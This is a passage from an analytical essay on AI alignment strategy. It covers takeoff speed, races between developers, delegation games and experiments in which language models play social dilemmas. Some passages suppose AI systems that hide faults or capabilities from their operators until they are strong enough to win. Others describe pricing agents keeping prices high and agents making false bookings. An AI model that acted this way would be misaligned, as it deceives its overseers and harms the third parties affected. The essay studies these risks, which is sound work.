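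There is some reason to expect hidden failures. Developers have a commercial reason to remove the faults that customers notice, and the training that removes them can also teach a system to conceal the rest. If a social network ranks posts by clicks, users dislike the result, so the company has reason to change the ranking. If the network shows people only what they already agree with, most are content, so that fault lasts longer, though outsiders can still see it. A fault that nobody connects with the ranking could last indefinitely. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, is more optimistic. In 2022 he argued that if people used slightly misaligned AI systems widely, they would find the misalignment fairly obvious, and that small catastrophes would make the larger danger more obvious too.

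People can also see a fault without knowing how to repair it, as Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into alignment research, argued in 2021. Programmers often can see software doing the wrong thing and still can't fix it. Byrnes therefore compares the length of the takeoff with the time that alignment research will take. If takeoff lasts N years and the research takes N + 1, people run out of time however large N is. Extra researchers don't necessarily help, because some steps have to wait for others. Once somebody finds a method, every relevant developer still has to accept it, which could take years or decades, given how slowly standards committees and treaties move. Byrnes thinks a hundred-year takeoff would be slow enough. Ten years might be enough if the solution were cheap, easy to understand and found almost at once.

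Yudkowsky is pessimistic about how people would react to early warnings. In a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he imagined a fairly weak system that has learned to avoid whatever its operators would detect as bad. He thought the operators would most likely be pleased with its good behaviour. If they became alarmed and stopped to align it, he thought they would fail and somebody else would go ahead anyway.

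### How many systems, and how close together

A lead of a given length matters more when progress is faster. If the leading company is seven weeks ahead of its closest rivals, its lead is longer than an entire fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense, so it might finish its takeoff before its rivals begin theirs.

The same seven-week gap would matter much less in a slower takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's model, which predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year. Seven weeks is less than 5% of three years, so several companies would reach each stage at almost the same time.

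A short lead may grow once AI does most of the research, because a company with a slightly better system might improve it faster than its rivals improve theirs. Companies may also have stronger systems that they haven't released, so outsiders can't be sure how long the lead is. But some developers publish models that anyone can download. If these models trailed the leaders by, say, six months during a three-year takeoff, thousands of people would have access to most new abilities well before the takeoff ended.

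The starting date also matters. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* acknowledges that a slow takeoff would probably involve more actors and spread powerful models more widely. But it argues that if takeoff begins soon, the leaders are more likely to be today's mostly Western group of companies, which may coordinate more easily than whoever would replace them.

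Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, explained how the number of AI systems affects what alignment requires. If the first system to pass some threshold decides the outcome, somebody has to get alignment right only once, but on the first try. If power is spread out and a few bad systems can do only limited damage, it may be enough for most developers to get it right, and they can copy each other's successes. If any single bad system can cause a global catastrophe, everybody has to get it right every time. Yudkowsky thought this last case hopeless because, with enough attempts, somebody will eventually fail.

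For example, suppose each developer has a 95% chance of aligning its system and one failure means disaster. With one developer, the chance of avoiding disaster is 95%. With thirty developers who succeed or fail independently, it is 0.95^30, or about 21%. It would be higher if their failures were correlated, because their successes would be correlated too. So a slow takeoff gives people more time to find a method, but may require far more developers to use it.

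### Time for institutions to react

If world output doubled in four years, as in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, it would grow by about 19% a year. It now grows by roughly 3% a year and takes about 25 years to double. Governments could hardly overlook the change. Small accidents would probably also frighten people while there was still time to change the law. In a fast takeoff, most governments would have little warning. Alexander notes in the same Astral Codex Ten post that this has one advantage, because a careful developer with the first powerful system could do everything right without lobbying anybody.

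Yudkowsky doubts that the warning would be so clear. Regulators must approve new products before ordinary people can buy them, and he has said in earnest that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. Capable systems might also hide what they can do. Alexander gives the example of an AI that wants to destroy humanity and has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months. If it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that can do this, its best plan is to seem harmless for a year, and economic growth might look unremarkable during that time.

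Even a danger that everyone can see may get a weak response. Yudkowsky's example in 2021 was Covid, which came in fairly predictable waves. Once the rich countries had most of their vaccines, they did not hurry to build more factories, and the FDA kept to its usual pace. Early political work can also go out of date. If AI transforms the economy before any really dangerous system arrives, a law passed before the takeoff may regulate companies that no longer matter.

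### The alignment tax at either speed

Byrnes also argues that a low alignment tax is useful at any speed. In a fast takeoff, some organizations will accept the tax and others won't, so a low tax makes it more likely that one of those accepting it finishes first. In a slow takeoff with many developers, the outcome doesn't depend on a single winner, so as many developers as possible have to accept the tax, and they are more likely to agree if it is small.

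Byrnes thinks everyone might comply if safety adds 1% to training time. Companies already have reasons to make safe systems, because they want to control their own products, avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, and keep employees who care about their children's future. He is much less hopeful if safety takes 100 times as much computing power and three more years of testing. For a 100-day training run, 1% is one day, which a company with a seven-week lead could easily spare. A hundred times the computing would take 10,000 days on the same machines, or about 27 years.

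This seems right, and it is probably the best argument that some of the same work is useful at both speeds. But the alignment tax has to meet a different standard at each speed. In a fast takeoff, it must delay the careful developer by less than that developer's lead. In a slow one, it must be small enough that even the least willing developer will accept it, at least if one bad system can do enormous harm.

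A slow takeoff also leaves time for governments to require safe methods. Suppose a safe method adds 20% to the cost of a model. Without a law, developers who use it may lose customers to those who don't. If a government requires it, complying doesn't put a developer behind its domestic competitors, though foreign rivals might still gain. Cheap safe methods are valuable whether takeoff is fast or slow, but in a slow takeoff regulation can partly substitute for them. Someone who worked out how to inspect AI companies might then do as much good as someone who halved the added cost.

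### Assuming that the system is all-powerful

Yudkowsky's chapter gives a different reason to prepare for a fast takeoff, arguing that people who do so will also be ready for a slow one. He treats absolute power as "a conservative engineering assumption" because it exposes broken designs. If an AI would hurt people once it had magic powers, he says, its design is wrong whatever its real powers are. For example, an AI might manage a warehouse well but turn the whole town into warehouses if it could. The town would be safe only while the AI was too weak to do this, and nobody would know how long that would last.

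Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to strategy, arguing that plans that assume slow improvement can fail catastrophically if there is a sudden jump, while plans for a sudden jump should do no harm if AI improves slowly. In the slow case, people could switch to getting most developers to build safe systems, and their earlier technical work would still be useful. He thought sharp jumps were the most likely outcome, but he meant his argument to hold even for readers who think them less likely.

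The switch may be harder than he suggests. In the same chapter he warns that strategies that need most people's cooperation take enormous effort and are sometimes workable "if you have decades". Someone who waits to see whether takeoff is slow before starting to build a political movement could easily be too late.

The assumption is also conservative only about how powerful a system might be. A design that stays safe at any level of power may still fail to protect against dangers that come from the number of systems or the rivalry between their owners. If slow takeoff brings dangers of its own, researchers who work on the all-powerful case have less time to study them.

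Some designs that fail the test might also be worth having. Drexler's proposal for many limited systems that check each other would probably fail it, because all-powerful systems could get around the checks, but it might still do a lot of good during a slow takeoff.

A plan that works at any takeoff speed is not necessarily the best one. Suppose a slow takeoff has an 80% chance and a fast one 20%. Plan A works half the time if takeoff is slow and never if it is fast, while plan B works 5% of the time at either speed. Plan A then has a 40% chance of success (0.8 × 0.5), eight times that of plan B. Plan B would be the better choice only if a slow takeoff had less than a 10% chance. Different people can pursue each plan, though, and somebody should probably work on the fast case even if most people do not.

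### Which research is useful

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) makes the best-known case for expecting a slow takeoff. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build slightly worse versions of extremely intelligent AI first, and those will already change the world almost as much. Likewise, AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Christiano thinks most technologies have developed this way, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

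Yudkowsky replied that a forerunner with 95% of the technology may have far less than 10% of the effect. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain design, yet they have not got 10% of the way to the Moon. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI developers will work directly on making their systems useful. He was not certain, and gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Alexander came away thinking that the chimpanzee comparison deserved little weight.

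In 2022, Shlegeris described how takeoff speed changes what alignment researchers should do. In a fast takeoff, he argued, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, so people who already worry about human extinction will do most of the alignment research, and their job is simply to solve the problem. In a slow takeoff, companies will meet many alignment problems in ordinary products and pay people to work on them, so those who worry today should work out which parts of the problem the companies will neglect. He described this as a collaboration across time with a larger group of researchers, who will be in charge of the powerful systems but may not be cautious enough.

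His example was using existing models to help people judge the answers of new ones. He had once seen this as a clever proposal that people outside the field would not have thought of. He now thought that developers would obviously do a simple version of it anyway, and that the useful contribution was to study how far it could go. If he is right, takeoff speed changes a sensible alignment researcher's daily work, even if the goal stays the same.

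One reader who disagreed with Shlegeris doubted that the companies' work would carry over to more powerful systems. Engineers who notice that a self-driving car is exploiting a flaw in its scoring might add a patch, such as a slight preference for looking at street signs, and then add a thousand more. The car would drive acceptably, but the patches would not help anyone align a system that runs a factory. Another reader argued that, on most reasonable definitions of alignment, people with no special fear of extinction already do most of the research. If so, his advice to look for what others neglect is good at any takeoff speed.

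Speed also affects the choice of method. A sudden breakthrough is more likely to produce a first powerful system quite unlike anything that exists today, and an abstract theory of how an ideal agent reasons might still apply to such a system. In a slow takeoff, powerful systems are more likely to descend from today's neural networks, which researchers can already experiment on.

Byrnes thinks at least one kind of research has to happen early in either case, which is working out which approaches to general AI can be made safe. He counted about a dozen research programmes that might lead to general AI, and some may be much easier to make safe than others. People can steer money towards the safer ones only while the rest are far from working, because once somebody publishes nearly finished code for a powerful system, others will use it. The argument was stronger in 2021 than it is now, because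 all of today's leading general-purpose systems follow the same deep-learning approach. It would matter again if researchers showed that this approach could not be made safe, since a ban would also be easier to agree on early.

### Comparing the risks

A commenter on Critch's 2021 essay on multipolar failure argued that slower takeoff reduces both the danger from a single unaligned system and the danger from interactions among many systems, but reduces the single-system danger much more. With enough time, people can catch a system that would otherwise behave well until it was strong enough to win. Disasters among many systems can still happen slowly if people fail to coordinate for years while they can see things going wrong. The commenter knew of no exact precedent for that much stupidity, but thought it possible. So if takeoff is slow enough, most of the remaining risk comes from interactions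 among many systems.

The following numbers are invented, but they show what this would mean for a new researcher.

| Chance of disaster from | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| One unaligned system | 40% | 5% |
| Interactions among many systems | 20% | 15% |

Both risks are lower when takeoff is slow. In the fast case, halving the risk from one unaligned system removes 20 percentage points of risk, and halving the risk from interactions removes 10. In the slow case, the reductions are 2.5 and 7.5 points, so halving the risk from interactions becomes the better project.

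Critch's estimates in the same discussion are consistent with this. He put the chance of a unipolar takeover of the world at no more than about 3%. He gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humans died out.

The 5% is probably the weakest entry in the table, because it depends on the assumption that time is enough to deal with a single system's faults. If many of those faults are hidden, or visible but impossible to repair, the figure could be several times higher. The two rows are also hard to separate, because an unaligned system can make a conflict among many systems worse. So the commenter may be right about the direction of the change but wrong that interactions become the main danger.

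Of the four readings of "prerequisite", *best use of the next researcher* depends most on speed, as the invented numbers illustrate. *Sufficient* is most plausible if one careful developer finishes far ahead of everyone else, and least plausible if dozens of developers have comparable systems. *First in time* is reasonable in a fast takeoff, because people will have no chance to do the work later. In a slow takeoff, Byrnes's arguments support starting alignment research early, but not leaving other problems until it is finished. Only *necessary* holds across takeoff speeds, though it becomes weaker if takeoff is slow enough for people to build defences that can withstand systems they never managed to align.

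## When aligned systems serve people in conflict

Interactions among many AI systems can go badly even if every system is aligned with its principal. If so, aligning a single system is not *sufficient* for a good outcome at any takeoff speed.

Suppose two farms pump water from the same underground reservoir, and each owner has an AI agent that decides every season whether to save water or pump freely. The table shows each farm's earnings, with Farm A's first.

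| | B's agent saves | B's agent pumps |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent saves** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A's agent pumps** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each owner wants to earn as much as possible, and each agent pursues only its owner's goal. If B's agent saves, A's agent earns 5 by pumping and 3 by saving. If B's agent pumps, A's agent earns 1 by pumping and 0 by saving. Pumping is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Both agents pump, and the farms earn a total of 2 when they could have earned 6, even though neither agent disobeyed its owner or made a mistake.

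Both owners would have done better with less faithful agents. If both agents had refused to drain a shared reservoir, regardless of what their owners wanted, each farm would have earned 3. But neither owner gains by being the only one with such an agent, because a farm that saves water next to one that pumps it earns nothing.

The example assumes the owners can't make a deal. If they could sign a contract that a court would enforce, a faithful agent would advise its owner to sign. Repeated dealings can also help. Suppose each season has a probability p of being followed by another, and each agent saves until the other pumps, then pumps every season after that. Saving every season is worth 3/(1 − p) to a farm, and pumping now is worth 5 + p/(1 − p). Saving is at least as good if p is 1/2 or more, so neighbours who expect to deal with each other for decades have reason to cooperate.

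This breaks down if both sides know which season is the last. Nobody can punish pumping in the last season afterward, so both agents pump then. They then have nothing to lose by pumping in the season before, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) turns examples like this into a general theory. In a delegation game, each principal hands all decisions to one agent. The agents' choices determine payoffs for both the agents and the principals, and the two sets of payoffs can differ. In the paper's example, two driverless cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road.

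| Car 1 takes | Car 2 takes | Payoffs to cars 1 and 2 | Payoffs to passengers 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | Autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront | Autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it. The passengers get a total of 5, but they could have had 10 if the first car had gone along the beach. The first car ignored its passenger's preference for the coast, which is a failure of control, and the two cars crowded onto the same road, which is a failure of cooperation.

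Alignment would help more here than it did on the farms. Cars that shared their passengers' preferences could settle on the outcome worth 10, but they could also settle on the reverse, with the first car on the autobahn and the second by the beach, which is worth only 6. Neither car could then do better for its passenger by changing only its own route. Game theorists call such an outcome an equilibrium, and a game can have several.

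Sourbut and colleagues divide control and cooperation each into alignment (what the agents want) and capabilities (how well they pursue it). Single-system alignment is only one of these four parts, individual alignment.

| | Alignment | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | Individual alignment: does the agent want what its principal wants? | Individual capability: does the agent choose well, given what it wants? |
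| **Cooperation** | Collective alignment: do the agents want similar things? | Collective capability: can the agents avoid outcomes that are bad for all of them? |

Each cell has a measure that runs from 0 to 1. To compare an agent's preferences with its principal's, one first has to remove differences of scale, because a payoff of 6 for one and 4 for the other may only reflect different units. The method subtracts a central value from each list of payoffs and divides by the size of what is left. Then

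individual alignment = 1 − ½ × (distance between the two adjusted lists)

In the worked example, the distance between a car's preferences and its passenger's is the largest gap between their adjusted payoffs on any outcome. In the order of the table, the first car's adjusted payoffs are 0, 1, −1/3 and −1, and its passenger's are −1, 0, 1 and 0. The largest gap is 4/3, so the car's alignment score is 1/3. The second car's score is 5/6. A score of 1 means identical preferences. With the more exact distance measures that the theory calls for, a score of 0 means exactly opposite preferences.

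Individual capability is how far an agent gets from its worst available payoff to its best, as a fraction, given what the others do. If the other car takes the autobahn, a car can get a payoff of 2 or 3, so one with a capability of 0.9 gets at least 2.9 on average. Collective alignment compares each agent's preferences with those of an imaginary agent that cares only about the total payoff, and gives more weight to agents with more at stake. The two cars have a collective alignment of 1/3.

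Collective capability measures how far the agents get beyond the worst equilibrium:

agents' payoff ≥ w_ε + CC × (w* − w₀)

Here CC is collective capability, w* is the best average payoff the agents could reach, and w₀ is their average payoff in the worst equilibrium if they all choose perfectly. w_ε is the worst average payoff they might settle on, given their actual individual capabilities. The measure doesn't depend on whether the agents use contracts, conversation or habit to do better.

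The farm agents have perfect individual alignment and capability. Their collective capability is 0 because they end up in the only equilibrium. Their collective alignment is about 0.08 by the distance measure used in the paper's experiments. With a collective capability of 0.5, the two farms would together earn at least 2 + 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 4.

The main theorem limits how much the principals can lose on average, compared with their best possible outcome:

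loss ≤ (4K/n) × Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r* × [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

The first term is the loss from imperfect individual alignment. It sums each agent's shortfall from perfect alignment, 1 − IAᵢ, weighted by m̂ᵢ, which is how strongly its principal cares. K is a constant that depends on the distance measure, and n is the number of principals. The first part inside the square brackets is the loss from poor individual choices, and the second is the loss from poor cooperation. The factor r* converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units.

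R covers cases in which agents weigh their principals' interests wrongly against each other. Suppose one agent treats its owner's late dinner as seriously as another treats its owner's missed operation. Both agents could be perfectly aligned and cooperate perfectly, yet still strike a bad bargain between the two owners. R can be set to zero if the same conversion rate holds for every agent-principal pair, or if all the agents have the same preferences.

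For the farms, the first term is 0 because the agents are aligned, and w₀ − w_ε is 0 because they choose perfectly. That leaves (1 − 0) × (3 − 1) = 2. Each farm lost 2, earning 1 instead of 3, so the limit is exact in this case. The whole loss comes from the part of the formula that aligning a single system does not change.

Such losses can be much larger. Suppose each farm earned 0.995 if both saved and 0.005 if both pumped, while a farm that pumped alone earned 1 and left the other with 0. Faithful agents would still pump, and each farm would lose 0.99 out of a possible 1 compared with both saving. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can come arbitrarily close to total.

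Agents that want almost the same thing can fail too. In the traveller's dilemma, an airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner what theirs was worth. It pays both owners the lower claim, plus a small bonus for whoever made it and minus a small penalty for the other. Both travellers want both claims to be high, but each gains by claiming slightly less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to make the lowest claim allowed. As the range of possible claims grows, collective alignment approaches 1 and the loss approaches the maximum.

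The paper describes solving all four problems as "both necessary *and* sufficient" in general. The theorem supports "sufficient" better than "necessary", because it guarantees a small loss when the measures are high and the agents weigh their principals fairly, but doesn't guarantee a large loss when a measure is low. For example, the two unfaithful farm agents that refused to drain the reservoir would score badly on individual alignment but still earn their owners 3 each.

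The experiments used randomly generated games with about ten outcomes each. Three of the measures stayed at 0.9 while the fourth rose from 0 to 1, with 25 new games at each step. The principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capabilities, which the paper attributes to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, though the theorem's limit was looser there. In another test of 100 random games, alignment was far easier to estimate from observed play than capabilities were, because someone who only sees two agents working together can't tell how well either would do alone.

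These results show that the formulas behave as expected, but the games contained no real AI systems. The theory also assumes that each principal has one agent and takes no actions themselves, so an owner who notices that the well is running dry can't step in.

### Language models in social dilemmas

Language models face such dilemmas in laboratory games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports tests of 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. One was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the farms. The models read the rules as text, with neutral labels for the two choices, and saw the results of earlier rounds. They played against each other and against fixed strategies such as tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

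The cooperation rate ran from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-round versions. If agents chose independently of each other at these rates, two that cooperated 71.5% of the time would together earn about 5.3 per round out of a possible 6, and two that cooperated 1.5% of the time would earn about 2.1. In a mixed pair, the cooperative agent would earn about 0.3 and the other about 3.8. These figures are only a rough guide because real models react to each other, but the gap in the mixed pair is a reason an owner might not want the more cooperative agent.

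The models differed even more in the last round. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth, when nobody could punish it for defecting. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time at that point.

The models had no principal in these games, only a description of the rules, so the second pattern is not necessarily better aligned. If an owner had asked for as many points as possible, an agent that cooperated in the last round would have been working against its owner. The experiment shows how models tend to behave when nobody tells them whose interests to serve.

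Affonso found that a model's developer was a better predictor of whether it would cooperate than its size, reasoning ability or generation. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its two smallest about 40%. OpenAI's small models fell from 50% to 1.5% over successive generations, while Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57%. Because the rates changed so much between generations, they are probably a poor guide to models released since.

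Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied a public goods game, which extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, they chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into their group's common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and shared it equally among the group's members. If all seven joined the same group, an agent got back only about 0.23 (1.6/7) of each token it put in, so each agent earned the most by keeping everything, even though the group earned the least if everyone did so. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing other members. Each token spent on punishment cost its target three.

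| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Agents contributing 5 or less | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini (reasoning model) | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning model) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

If everyone had joined the group with sanctions and left the extra tokens unspent, full cooperation would have earned 52 tokens and contributing nothing would have earned 40. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, earned slightly less than 40. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, similarly found that groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less over repeated play.

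The evidence that reasoning makes models less cooperative is mixed. At higher reasoning effort, o3-mini's contributions rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, although its payoffs fell. All the models in the public goods game are also old now. The results suggest that greater ability doesn't reliably lead to cooperation, and that a developer's training choices can make models much more or less cooperative. None of these experiments measured whether models that are better aligned with a principal cooperate more. The farm example suggests that they may not if their principals are selfish.

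More cooperation isn't always better. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which pricing agents built on language models settled on prices above the competitive level. Two competing shops setting prices are in a prisoner's dilemma, and their customers are better off if the shops don't cooperate. An agent that keeps prices high may be perfectly faithful to its owner and still, together with its rival, harm both shops' customers.

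### Institutions as the target

Trivedi and colleagues conclude that researchers should prioritize cooperation over aligning individual systems. They call AI "solipsistic" when developers train and test it as though the world around it were fixed. Training data and test questions don't react to a model, but people, companies and other AI systems do. The more a system exploits a pattern in past behaviour, the more reason others have to change that behaviour, so a system can pass every test and still fail in use.

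Their opening example is set in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI systems make false restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking. Every system does what its developers designed it to do, but tables stand empty in restaurants that are officially full, and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that training AI systems to predict how others will react is not enough, because large-scale use of AI creates situations with no precedent in the data, and people change their behaviour once they know that somebody is predicting it. They also argue that in an open society people must be able to contest decisions that affect them, even if the predictions are accurate. They want developers to test models against opponents that adapt, and to design the rules for dealings between AI systems as carefully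 as the systems themselves.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call this approach "institutional alignment". They compare training on human judgments to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can scale to billions of agents. They point out that human societies don't rely on everyone being virtuous. A court, for example, can work whoever the judge and the lawyers are, because their roles are well defined. They suggest similar roles for AI systems, such as one at a labour department that checks a company's hiring software for bias. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes a related "governance graph" that sets rules for AI agents while they work.

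The farms show how an institution can succeed where faithful agents alone fail. Suppose the county fines a farm 3 for each season of free pumping. If the neighbour saves, pumping now earns 2 and saving earns 3. If the neighbour pumps, pumping earns −2 and saving earns 0. Both agents therefore save, although nobody has changed what they want. Any fine above 2 would be enough if inspectors caught every case, but it would have to be above 4 if they caught half.

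But the fine works only because each agent cares what its owner earns. An agent that wanted only to pump as much water as possible would ignore it, and the owner would go on paying. Rules that reward and punish principals therefore depend on agents being at least roughly aligned with their principals. The court example has the same limit, since a court can survive a few dishonest judges but not a majority. If the labour department's system and the company's system came from the same developer, they might share faults. These limits are a good reason to see institutions as a complement to single-system alignment, not a replacement.

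There is little evidence that such institutions would last among AI agents. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) describes simulations of agents that had to deal with each other to be productive, each with a written set of principles. Groups stayed aligned for longer when the principles made agents enforce good behaviour on one another, but alignment still eventually collapsed. Trivedi and colleagues and Evans and colleagues argue for the institutions they propose but do not test them.

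### The same failures among people

People drained reservoirs, overfished seas and fixed prices long before AI. If these problems come from the payoffs, it matters little whether the players are farmers or their software, and the existing remedies, such as contracts, water meters and competition law, still apply. On this view, the problem is real but doesn't need a separate AI research programme. AI researchers should make systems faithful, and lawyers, economists and governments should keep working on the rest.

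This idea has some merit. The public goods game came from an earlier experiment with people, in which about 93% of players had chosen the group with sanctions by the end, and most of them contributed heavily. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that economists' tools for human agents also suit AI agents. An employer who can't see how hard a miner works can pay a bonus for finding gold, which in their example raises the employer's expected profit from 1,000 to about 1,433. They suggest similar incentives and checks for AI agents that hide what they are doing. They consider one supervisor with several sub-agents, so their argument applies more directly to control than to conflict between principals.

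Trivedi and colleagues consider a related objection to their argument, that competition will produce cooperation without any special effort. They answer that cooperation among people depends on repeated dealings with easily identified partners and on punishment that arrives before the damage is done. AI agents often deal with each other anonymously, and their owners can retrain them or operate them through shell companies. A developer can also change a model's behaviour in days, while an organization may need months to respond and a legislature years.

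People may behave more dishonestly when they delegate to AI agents, according to research Affonso cites. The agents' own behavior can also change abruptly. A business that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would have gone from a model that cooperated 50% of the time to one that cooperated 6% of the time, probably without knowing it. Because many customers share the same agent, thousands of companies could go through such a change at once, whereas even a single human workforce rarely changes character that quickly.

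The reply seems right about the remedies, since most of what would save the reservoir is ordinary water law, which doesn't take an AI laboratory to write. But it seems to dismiss the research too quickly. Somebody has to find out how groups of AI agents behave, how one agent can check another's promises, and whether a new version of a model still keeps the promises the earlier version made. These are technical questions, even if aligned systems might eventually help to answer them.

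In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) treated cooperation among AI systems as a separate research area. On three-level scales, they rated it highest for importance and neglect and lowest for ease of progress. They rated research on making AI systems averse to seeking power, which is much closer to single-system alignment, equally high for importance and neglect but in the middle for ease of progress. These were rough estimates, and cooperation has attracted more work since, but by those ratings one more researcher would have done slightly more good working on a single system.

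## Races between AI developers

Conflict can also do damage earlier, while people are still building the systems. Suppose two companies expect to finish a powerful AI system at about the same time, and both know an alignment method that takes three months to apply. If only one applies it, that company will probably finish second. If finishing second means losing most of the market, each company has a reason to skip the method, just as each farm had a reason to pump. But here, people outside the companies could bear most of the loss. So even if the first powerful system determines the outcome, having an alignment method may not be *sufficient* for a good one, because the winner may not have used it.

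### Capability, safety and enmity

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled such a race between n teams. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That system works as intended with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

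A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e = 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so skill matters more relative to caution when μ is larger. If μ is 10, teams usually differ by several points, and cutting precautions rarely changes who wins. If μ is 0.5, the weakest team can beat the strongest by cutting enough precautions.

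Suppose two teams are racing with μ = 1 and e = 1, and nobody knows how capable either team is. If both choose complete safety (a level of 1), each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. But a team that lowers its safety to 0.8 while its rival stays at 1 wins 68% of the time and expects 0.68 × 0.8 ≈ 0.54. The rival then has a reason to lower its safety too.

To find where the cutting stops, consider a small cut ε from a safety level s that every team shares. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s − s(1 − e) = se. It also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

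ε × se/μ = ε/n, so s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, s is 0.5. Disaster then occurs half the time, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be if both chose complete safety.

The paper's formulas also cover teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

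| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity makes every case safer, because a team that minds a rival's success less has less reason to cut precautions. Extra teams make every case in the table more dangerous, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

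Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the world is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If everyone knows all the capabilities, the strongest team wins, but the size of its lead limits how careful it can be. Suppose it leads the second team by Δ and chooses safety level s. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. This is worth doing if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), the second team's expected payoff from letting the leader win, where e is the enmity between teams. The leader is therefore secure only up to s = Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, its highest secure safety level is 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

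They recommend building trust between teams, merging teams, and agreeing to take more care than teams would if they simply raced. The model cannot represent such agreements, because each team chooses once and never sees a rival respond.

### Later models

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to a top speed of 1. A safety threshold, representing the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle, rises at a speed g below 1. Whenever the more capable firm is past the threshold, a disaster can occur that ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at rate β as its rival's increases.

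In the simplest version, the risk of disaster beyond the threshold is a constant λ per unit of time. Two cutoffs then decide what happens:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms race, and no agreement to stay at the threshold can last.
- If λ is between that and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is stable and racing is not.

The first cutoff is how much faster profits grow if both firms race than if both keep pace. The second is how much profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races. With invented values of α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A risk of 0.7 lies between them, so firms might either race or slow down, and a firm that slows down alone may lose its lead.

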